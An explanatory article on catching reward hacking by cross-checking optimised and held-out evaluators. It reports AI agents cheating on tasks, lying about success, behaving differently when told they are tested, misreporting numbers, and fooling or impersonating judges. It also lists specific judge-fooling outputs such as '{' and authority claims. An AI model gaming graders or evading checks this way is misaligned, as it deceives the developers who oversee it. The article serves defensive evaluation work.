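# Combining reward models, LLM judges and human review to catch reward hacking in evaluation

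## The safeguard in outline

Cross-checking with a held-out evaluator is a safeguard used in testing AI language models. Developers usually score a model's outputs automatically, and they often train the model to raise those same scores. The model can then learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get no better. To catch this, an evaluation team scores the same outputs again with an evaluator that was not used in training, and people review the cases where the two scores conflict.

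The model under evaluation is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. The *target quality* is what the evaluation ought to measure, such as helpfulness or working code. Nobody can observe it perfectly, so reward models, LLM judges and human reviewers all estimate it, at very different costs.

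### Reward models, LLM judges and people

A *reward model* turns an output into a number. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and train a model to predict the choice. The usual recipe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

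P(people choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted odds that a person would prefer one over the other are even. If one leads by two points, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is about 88%. Most of the cost is paying for the human comparisons at the start. After that, scoring an output takes one pass through the model, which is little enough computation to grade every output in a training run.

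The reward model makes errors because it reduces many considerations to one number. If the preferred responses in its training pairs consistently had an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, it will score those features higher. It is also least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from, and strong training pushes a policy towards such outputs.

An *LLM judge* is a general language model instructed to grade an output or choose between two, sometimes using a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. It needs no preference data, so a team can set one up by writing a prompt. Each verdict requires a call to a large model, which is more expensive if the judge reasons at length first. The extra expense does not always improve accuracy. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, ran a three-year-old translation scorer with only 550 million parameters on the hard part of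 a reward-model benchmark. For English into Chinese, it picked the translation people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese into English, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

Judges and reward models share many faults. Gehrmann's survey lists favoring long answers, confident answers and style over content, as well as sensitivity to the order of two answers. Longer instructions seem to help little, since two studies in the survey found that the level of detail in a prompt had little effect on the judge's performance.

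Gehrmann also asked several language models whether a summary's content was attributable to its source article. The models matched the human label on 70 to 74% of the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agree with one another 73% of the time on this task. Each of these two models disagreed with the human label on at least 26% of the summaries, but they disagreed with each other on only 11%, so both must have differed from the label on about a fifth or more of the summaries. Some of these mismatches are probably due to noise in the labels. The rest are *shared error*, mistakes that several evaluators make on the same output, which comparing their verdicts will not reveal.

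A *human reviewer* reads the output and can check a fact or run the code. Human review is the slowest and most expensive source of verdicts, and Gehrmann notes that experts who can judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire. People also disagree in good faith because their cultures and experience differ. Non-experts often do worse than existing automatic evaluators, and there is some evidence that reinforcement learning produces errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. The safeguard treats human verdicts as fallible, but as better evidence than automatic ones.

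### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising an evaluator's score by exploiting its errors or gaps, without the intended improvement. Wang and colleagues write r\*(x, y) for the true quality of output y on prompt x, r̃(x, y) for the evaluator's score, and Δ = r\* − r̃ for the proxy gap. In their account, hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r\* gets worse. The definition above is broader because it also covers a score that rises while quality stays the same. In both cases, the reported score overstates the improvement.

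In one harmless case of reward hacking, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. OpenAI published an explanation in April 2026, which Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and this model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures than to similar outputs that did not. The versions of ChatGPT learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their outputs in training later models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

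*Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem by retiring the personality, removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees who tried it in the coding tool Codex immediately noticed the habit. The training score could not have revealed the problem, because the goblin answers scored higher.

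Most counts of reward hacking concern something blunter, namely agents that cheat on coding and security tasks. Rogero collects several from 2026:

- The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.
- The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it.
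- In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found severe misconduct, such as lying about success, in nearly 2%.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

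The newest models do better on at least one public test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for older models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The improvement is not universal, as xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The margins of error are also wide, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

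A low rate may also partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). peralice ran the experiments over a couple of days and calls them tentative. Human reviewers can also be misled by a model's account of its own work. On a first skim, peralice took the grader's accusations for false alarms because Fable's account seemed so honest, but a closer reading showed that it misstated numbers in the code.

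All these percentages count agents caught cheating on tasks. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a policy to pad its answers or flatter the reader, which is the kind of hacking most likely to result from a reward model for prose.

### The protocol

An *optimised evaluator* is one whose scores developers used to train the policy or to select outputs, checkpoints or prompts. A *held-out evaluator* was used for none of these purposes, so the policy has had no training pressure to exploit its particular mistakes. Usually a reward model is the optimised evaluator and an LLM judge is the held-out one, but the roles can be reversed, for example when a judge supplies the training signal.

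The steps run in this order:

1. **Score with the optimised evaluator.** Run the policy on a fixed set of prompts and record the verdict on every output. An average alone is no use later.
2. **Score with the held-out evaluator.** It grades the same outputs, without access to the first set of scores.
3. **Compare case by case.** For each prompt, note whether the two verdicts agree.
4. **Send disagreements to people.** This is *escalation*, passing a case to a more trusted and more expensive evaluator. Where two automatic evaluators conflict in a choice between two answers, at least one has made a mistake (unless the answers are equally good), so human time spent there is likely to turn something up.
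5. **Audit some agreements at random.** Reviewers also grade a random draw of cases on which the evaluators agreed. Without this *random audit*, shared errors pass straight into the result.
6. **Report.** Publish a score that takes the human verdicts into account, along with the number of disagreements and what the audit found.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming tasks, used similar methods. It looked for cheating with hidden unit tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files, and verified these methods against human review and each other. The LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A separate second check is therefore worth adding only if it catches something the first one misses.

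### An invented example

Suppose a team has two *checkpoints*, versions of its policy saved at different points in training, and wants to know whether the later one, B, is better than the earlier one, A. It gets one answer from each checkpoint to each of 1,000 prompts. The reward model used in training and a held-out LLM judge each pick the better answer in every pair, with no ties. All the numbers are invented.

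| | Judge prefers B | Judge prefers A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model prefers B** | 480 | 220 | 700 |
| **Reward model prefers A** | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The protocol compares the evaluators prompt by prompt because their totals can hide disagreement. B wins 70% of the prompts by the reward model and 56% by the judge. Only the reward model chose B on 220 prompts, and only the judge did on 80, so the two conflict on 300 prompts. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the totals, so the 14-point gap reflects a net difference of only 140 prompts. A team that saw only the totals might conclude that the judge is a little stricter. Two evaluators could even report identical totals and still conflict on hundreds of prompts.

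Human reviewers judge the 300 conflicts. The lopsided split among these conflicts could mean that training taught B to score well with the reward model in ways the judge does not credit, or that the judge is biased against some harmless habit B picked up. The table can't distinguish these explanations, but reviewers often can by reading the answers. Their verdicts are also needed to estimate B's true share of wins, which could be anywhere from 48% to 78% even if every agreement is correct. Weighting the verdicts together with the audit gives a single estimate.

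The evaluators agree on the remaining 700 prompts, choosing B on 480 and A on 220. (The reward model also chose B on 700 prompts, but the matching totals are a coincidence.) The random audit draws from these 700 agreements. If both evaluators favor long answers and B has learned to write them, many of the 480 choices of B could be wrong without any sign of it in the table.

### Checking a score and producing a reward

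Developers also combine evaluators to produce the training reward. They may average several reward models, or subtract a penalty whenever a monitor flags cheating. Gehrmann notes that the post-training of Google's Gemini 2.5 used prompted rubric scores alongside learned reward models, and that a varied set of signals can ease the problems of optimising a single one. Combining evaluators this way may well improve the reward, but it does not provide an independent check, because training optimises the model against every evaluator that contributes to the reward.

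A monitor that works well early in training may miss misbehaviour later if its verdicts are used as penalties. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that monitors make errors, and that once their verdicts enter the reward, training can reinforce whatever misbehaviour they miss. They point to earlier experiments in which policies trained against LLM judges learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to catch, or to impersonate the judge. Gehrmann reaches a similar position from Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), arguing that people who build reward models and people who build evaluation metrics should share their methods, but that neither product can replace the other.

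In the invented example, the team might be tempted to add the judge's verdicts to the reward and train a new checkpoint, C. The reward model and the judge would then probably agree more often about C than they did about B. C might be better, or it might have learned the mistakes of both evaluators, and the team would have no held-out evaluator to help it tell which.

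## Keep one evaluator out of optimisation

Even if an evaluator has no consistent flaw for a policy to exploit, random error can make it overstate the quality of answers chosen by its scores. Suppose a judge marks answers too high as often as too low. Over a large batch, the errors cancel and the average score is right. But if a team keeps only the top-scoring answer, that answer's score will tend to be too high, because an error in its favour helps an answer reach the top. Economists call this the *winner's curse* in auctions, where several bidders estimate an item's value and the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it.

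### A worked case: the best of 32

In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n outputs and the team keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Suppose n is 32 and the quality q of each output follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The judge's score is s = q + e, where the error e follows the same distribution and is independent of q.

The score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 32 standard normal draws averages about 2.07. The winning score therefore averages 1.41 × 2.07, or about 2.93.

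Part of that is quality and part is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for dividing it, which for averages of zero comes to:

E[q | s] = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The winner's quality averages about 1.46, and the judge's error adds another 1.46 to its score, so a team that reports the winning score claims twice the improvement it obtained.

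The selection was still worth doing. An output picked at random has an average quality of 0, and even a perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of only 2.07. The mistake is reporting the winner's score as its quality.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the overstatement for any number of candidates:

overstatement = mₙ × √(V(1 − λ))

Here mₙ is the average largest value among n standard normal draws, V is the variance of the judge's error, and λ is the judge's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real quality. Setting mₙ = 2.07, V = 1 and λ = ½ gives 1.46 again. With the same judge, the overstatement is 0.40 for two outputs, 0.73 for four and 1.25 for sixteen, so the first few candidates add the most. The overstatement also grows as the candidates become closer in quality. If all 32 outputs were equally good, λ would be 0 and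 the winner's entire score of 2.07 would be error. Late checkpoints from a single training run may be almost equally good.

A second judge, which played no part in the choice, now scores the winner. Its errors are as large as the first judge's, and the correlation between the two judges' errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The team selected an output with a high error from the first judge, which raises the second judge's error only in proportion to ρ. The second judge therefore overstates the winner by ρ × 1.46 on average, and the gap the team can see between the two scores averages (1 − ρ) × 1.46.

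In every row below, the first judge's score is 2.93 and the winner's true quality is 1.46.

| Error correlation ρ | Held-out score | Visible gap | Overstatement left in the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.78 | 0.15 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

When the judges' errors are unrelated, the held-out score is right on average, so the average gap between the two scores equals the whole overstatement. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is only 0.15, which a team could easily find reassuring, although the first score is as inflated as before. At a correlation of 1, the gap disappears but the overstatement remains. A large gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one means little unless the team has measured how far the judges' errors correlate. In principle, dividing the gap by (1 − ρ), where ρ is that correlation,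 recovers the overstatement, but the result is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is high. If the true value is 0.9 and the team assumes 0.8, it gets 0.73, half the right answer.

Running the same judge twice doesn't provide a held-out score, because the second run repeats the judge's bias. Arbuzov divides a judge's error into this lasting bias and noise that changes from one judgment to the next. If each makes up half of the error variance, the two runs have a ρ of 0.5, and the second reveals only half of the overstatement.

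Adding judges to the panel that makes the selection has a similar limit. Arbuzov gives a worked example of a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, with scores measured in log-odds. A single judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce that error to 0.66, but ten whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 0.89.

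### The same error in prompt tuning

The worked case assumes tidy distributions, but the effect is large in practice too. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set. The paper compares the final selection score with accuracy on 600 items the loop never used. In pre-registered runs, the selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

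They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own score showed an improvement of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real improvement was 19.2. On grade-school maths, it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the starting program.

Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain. It also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain.

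Hu and Tang graded answers by fixed rules, so the inflation came from which items happened to be in the selection set, and new items were enough to remove it. But a judge's bias, such as favouring long answers, will carry over to new prompts, so a team that optimises against a judge needs a different evaluator as well as fresh prompts.

### When quality falls as the score rises

In the worked case, stricter selection always improves the outputs, but their quality rises less than their scores. Real optimisation can also make outputs worse, as Gao and colleagues measured in a classic 2022 study. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimised a policy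 against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from those of the original policy. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score grows roughly as αd when d is small, but the βd² term subtracts more as d increases. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement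 learning, d(α − β log d), also rises and then falls, but with a different shape.

Random error like that in the worked case can't explain the fall, because under the rule for dividing a score, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to reward models performing poorly on unfamiliar outputs. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the effect. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

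The experiment defined quality as whatever the gold model scored highly, so the gold model was in effect a perfect held-out evaluator, which no real team has. Gao and colleagues warned that the results might not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxies shared errors in predicting what people want, the proxies were further from human judgment than the gold scores indicate.

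*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the measurement at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Once K passes log M, only more data can increase the gain. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimisation behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback. This makes the best-of-32 case more realistic than it looks.

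### How training reinforces a loophole

Best-of-n can only pick from answers the policy already produces, but training changes the policy, so a trick that appears in one answer out of fifty can spread to most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* whether one can predict which trick will spread first.

Their judges had a simple job: compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Some judges nevertheless accept an answer that consists only of "{" or the words "Thought process:". The share of bad outputs that an evaluator accepts as good is its *false-positive rate*, and Lyu and colleagues measured it separately for 14 such patterns. A high rate does not by itself put a pattern at the top of the list, since training can only strengthen behaviour that the policy tries. They therefore multiply two numbers:

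exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate for it

In one run, for instance, 2.13% of the policy's outputs included a claim of authority ("my advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer), and the judge accepted 61% of these. Only 0.59% included a claim that some theorem proved the answer, but the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 outputs per training step, that comes to about 3.3 rewards a step for claims of authority and 1.4 for theorem claims. The policy exploited claims of authority first, although the judge accepted theorem claims at a higher rate.

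The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which hardly ever produces these patterns unprompted. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated the shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every share. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's false-positive rate.

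There were 36 main runs against seven judges, three of them controls with nothing planted. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited a planted pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest starting frequency in 2. In five runs, that pattern ranked highest on neither of the two factors that make up exposure. Lyu and colleagues then planted two patterns at a time, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern had higher exposure but the other was higher on one of the factors. In all six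 of these runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

All the exploitation in the main runs took place on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The reason lies in GRPO, the training method. GRPO has the policy answer each prompt several times, here eight, and judges each answer relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer receives an advantage (the weight with which training reinforces it) of

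√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of the answers on hard prompts, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of nearly 2. On easy prompts they accepted about two thirds, for an advantage of 0.7 or 0.8. The planted patterns worked equally often on both sets, but each success on a hard prompt carried about 2.6 times the weight, because a trick gets little more reward than an honest attempt when correct answers are common.

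Four further runs simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one pattern. Predictions recorded before training were correct about which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while predictions from the false-positive rate alone were correct in none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's ordinary outputs, so the pattern had almost no advantage for training to reinforce. In the two runs where the rule rejected the pattern that had won earlier, the policy exploited another one instead, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later.

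A judge's ordinary accuracy also poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its hard-prompt runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. The safest judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

These results come from one small policy and a fixed list of known tricks, at frequencies the researchers deliberately raised. The controls, with nothing planted, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first than of how often policies exploit flaws.

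Lyu and colleagues trained and scored each policy with the same judge, so what their result implies for a held-out judge is an inference. A pattern spreads when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. A held-out judge gives no reward, so training cannot reinforce patterns that exploit a flaw only that judge has. If the judge used in training shares the flaw, those patterns still spread, and the held-out judge accepts them.

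In two runs against the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy first exploited "{" and later switched to "Thought process:". A newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrongly accepts "{" on 84.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. If it had been the held-out judge in those runs, it would probably have missed the first exploit almost entirely and caught the second. xVerify would have caught both. Scoring a trained policy with other judges can test these predictions directly.

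### What counts as optimisation

Several common uses of an evaluator's scores end its held-out status, and some of them don't look like training.

- Training on the evaluator's scores is the obvious case. It includes using them to filter the training data, because the policy then learns from examples that carry the evaluator's errors.
- Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the output it keeps has an inflated score from whichever evaluator did the picking. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and fall under best-of-n just as they did under reinforcement learning.
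- Choosing a checkpoint is best-of-n with saved models in place of outputs. Arbuzov makes this point about picking the best of many checkpoints on one validation set.
- Tuning a prompt until the evaluator's score goes up is optimisation too, as the inflated gains in Hu and Tang's loops show. This applies to a person who tries ten system prompts by hand as much as to an automatic optimiser.

In the invented example of checkpoints A and B, the team can use the held-out judge to compare them and report the result. If it then releases the checkpoint the judge scored higher and quotes that score, the selection tends to inflate it. With two candidates the inflation is small (0.40 in the units of the worked case, against 1.46 with 32), but it accumulates if the team keeps using the same judge to make decisions.

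Adjusting the held-out judge can also do harm. If a team rewords the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the reward model's, the team has probably made their errors more correlated, which narrows the gap between their verdicts without improving the policy.

A policy may also work out what its grader rewards without receiving that grader's scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking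 a promise to a supervisor.

The models were checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run that had received no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more responsive to information about its grader. In another case, a checkpoint added irrelevant string-parsing code to its answer because a grading file in its working environment checked for it.

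The documents described the grader's preferences but gave no reward for following them. A policy like this could therefore also cater to a held-out judge if it can find out or guess the judge's criteria. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. It therefore makes sense to keep the held-out judge's prompt and rubric out of the policy's training data and out of any environment where the policy can read files.

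## Compare the two scores during training

To learn whether training drove the two evaluators' scores apart, a team has to grade checkpoints throughout the run with both evaluators. Grading the final checkpoint alone shows only how far apart the scores are at the end. The extra grading is modest, because the held-out evaluator only grades responses to a fixed set of test prompts at intervals, while the optimised one grades every output in training.

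### Scores that rise together and then separate

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The judge marked each criterion in a prompt's rubric as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, Qwen3-8B also answered prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and had no part in training.

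Both scores rose for roughly 240 steps. Sonnet's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising and reached 72%. In a second run, on science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A team watching only the training judge's score would have let the medical run continue for another 360 steps while the answers got worse by Sonnet's grading.

The direction of the two curves is better evidence than the distance between them. The medical scores were already 29 points apart before the curves diverged, and some of that gap may only mean that Sonnet marks more strictly. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the size of the gap. They reason that a judge with a fixed bias marks every checkpoint too high or too low by the same amount, which shifts its whole curve but can't make it fall while the other rises.

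However, a bias may not stay constant during training. If Sonnet gave lower scores to some harmless style that the policy gradually adopted, Sonnet's score would fall with no loss of quality. Yang and colleagues concede that the two curves alone cannot rule this out, so they also read the outputs. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question hit the length limit. A bias in Sonnet's scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the falling score.

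A bigger training judge may only delay the split. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, taught judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the grades of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained three policies against them. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges postponed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy ended up hacking its judge. (Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with gpt-oss-120b too, but only because they learned to fool it.)

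Large developers also run into this problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes reward hacking with a helpfulness reward model, along with worse performance on complex reasoning tasks.

### How much of the new credit is real

Two curves show that something went wrong but not how much of the rising score is false. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this for each rubric criterion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, again with rubric rewards, and did two runs per subject that differed only in the training judge.

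Their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose two training judges by how often each agreed with the panel's majority. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's errors were giving credit that the panel denied. In science, it did this on 19.8% of all criteria, and it denied credit that the panel gave on only 4.4%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini, which almost never denied credit that Sonnet would have given.

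The panel had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, it graded answers to 300 test prompts per subject, using the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between the two scores came from the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of new credit that all three panel members reject. This measure is conservative because it does not count a credit as false if only two of the three reject it.

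| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, about two thirds of the new medical credit was false by the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, about 25 points, so the effect isn't limited to a small model. The strong judge greatly reduced false credit but never eliminated it.

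The rate can rise even if the number of false credits doesn't. Suppose one checkpoint gains 100 equally weighted criteria, 39 of them falsely, and a later one gains 60, again 39 of them falsely. The rate rises from 39% to 65% only because genuine gains fell from 61 to 21. That drop is as useful to a team deciding whether to keep training as a rise in false credits would be, but the team should record the counts beside the rate to tell the two apart.

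A separate test of the medical runs gave similar results. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 prompts from the full HealthBench set. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. That drop erased 19% of the gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak-judge drop is only 1.5 points and each configuration ran once, so a repeat might not reproduce it. The evidence is firmer that 250 further steps with the weak judge brought no improvement, even though the training reward kept rising.

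Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on roughly 3,000 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1. These results support using the panel to correct the weak judge, but give little reason to prefer it to the strong one. The strong judge and the panel could also agree closely in part because they make the same errors.

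The false credits followed a few patterns that are useful to reviewers. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 of them. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related claim, or just the right topic, in place of the exact point. The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

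### Finding the turning point

A gap that widens at one checkpoint may be noise, which is why Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only after two raised evaluations in a row. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how precisely one can date the start of hacking by planting the flaw themselves. Their training reward was

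reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score came from an ordinary LLM judge. The bonus was 1 if a second judge spotted a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was either certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one medical and one for instruction following, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

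They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures had both crossed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The dates ran from step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, to step 478, for self-praise in instruction following, so a run that looks clean after 400 steps may still go wrong. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training generally took hold sooner. In most runs the choice of thresholds moved the date by less than 50 steps, but in one the date could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. When the change is gradual, there may be no single step at which it starts.

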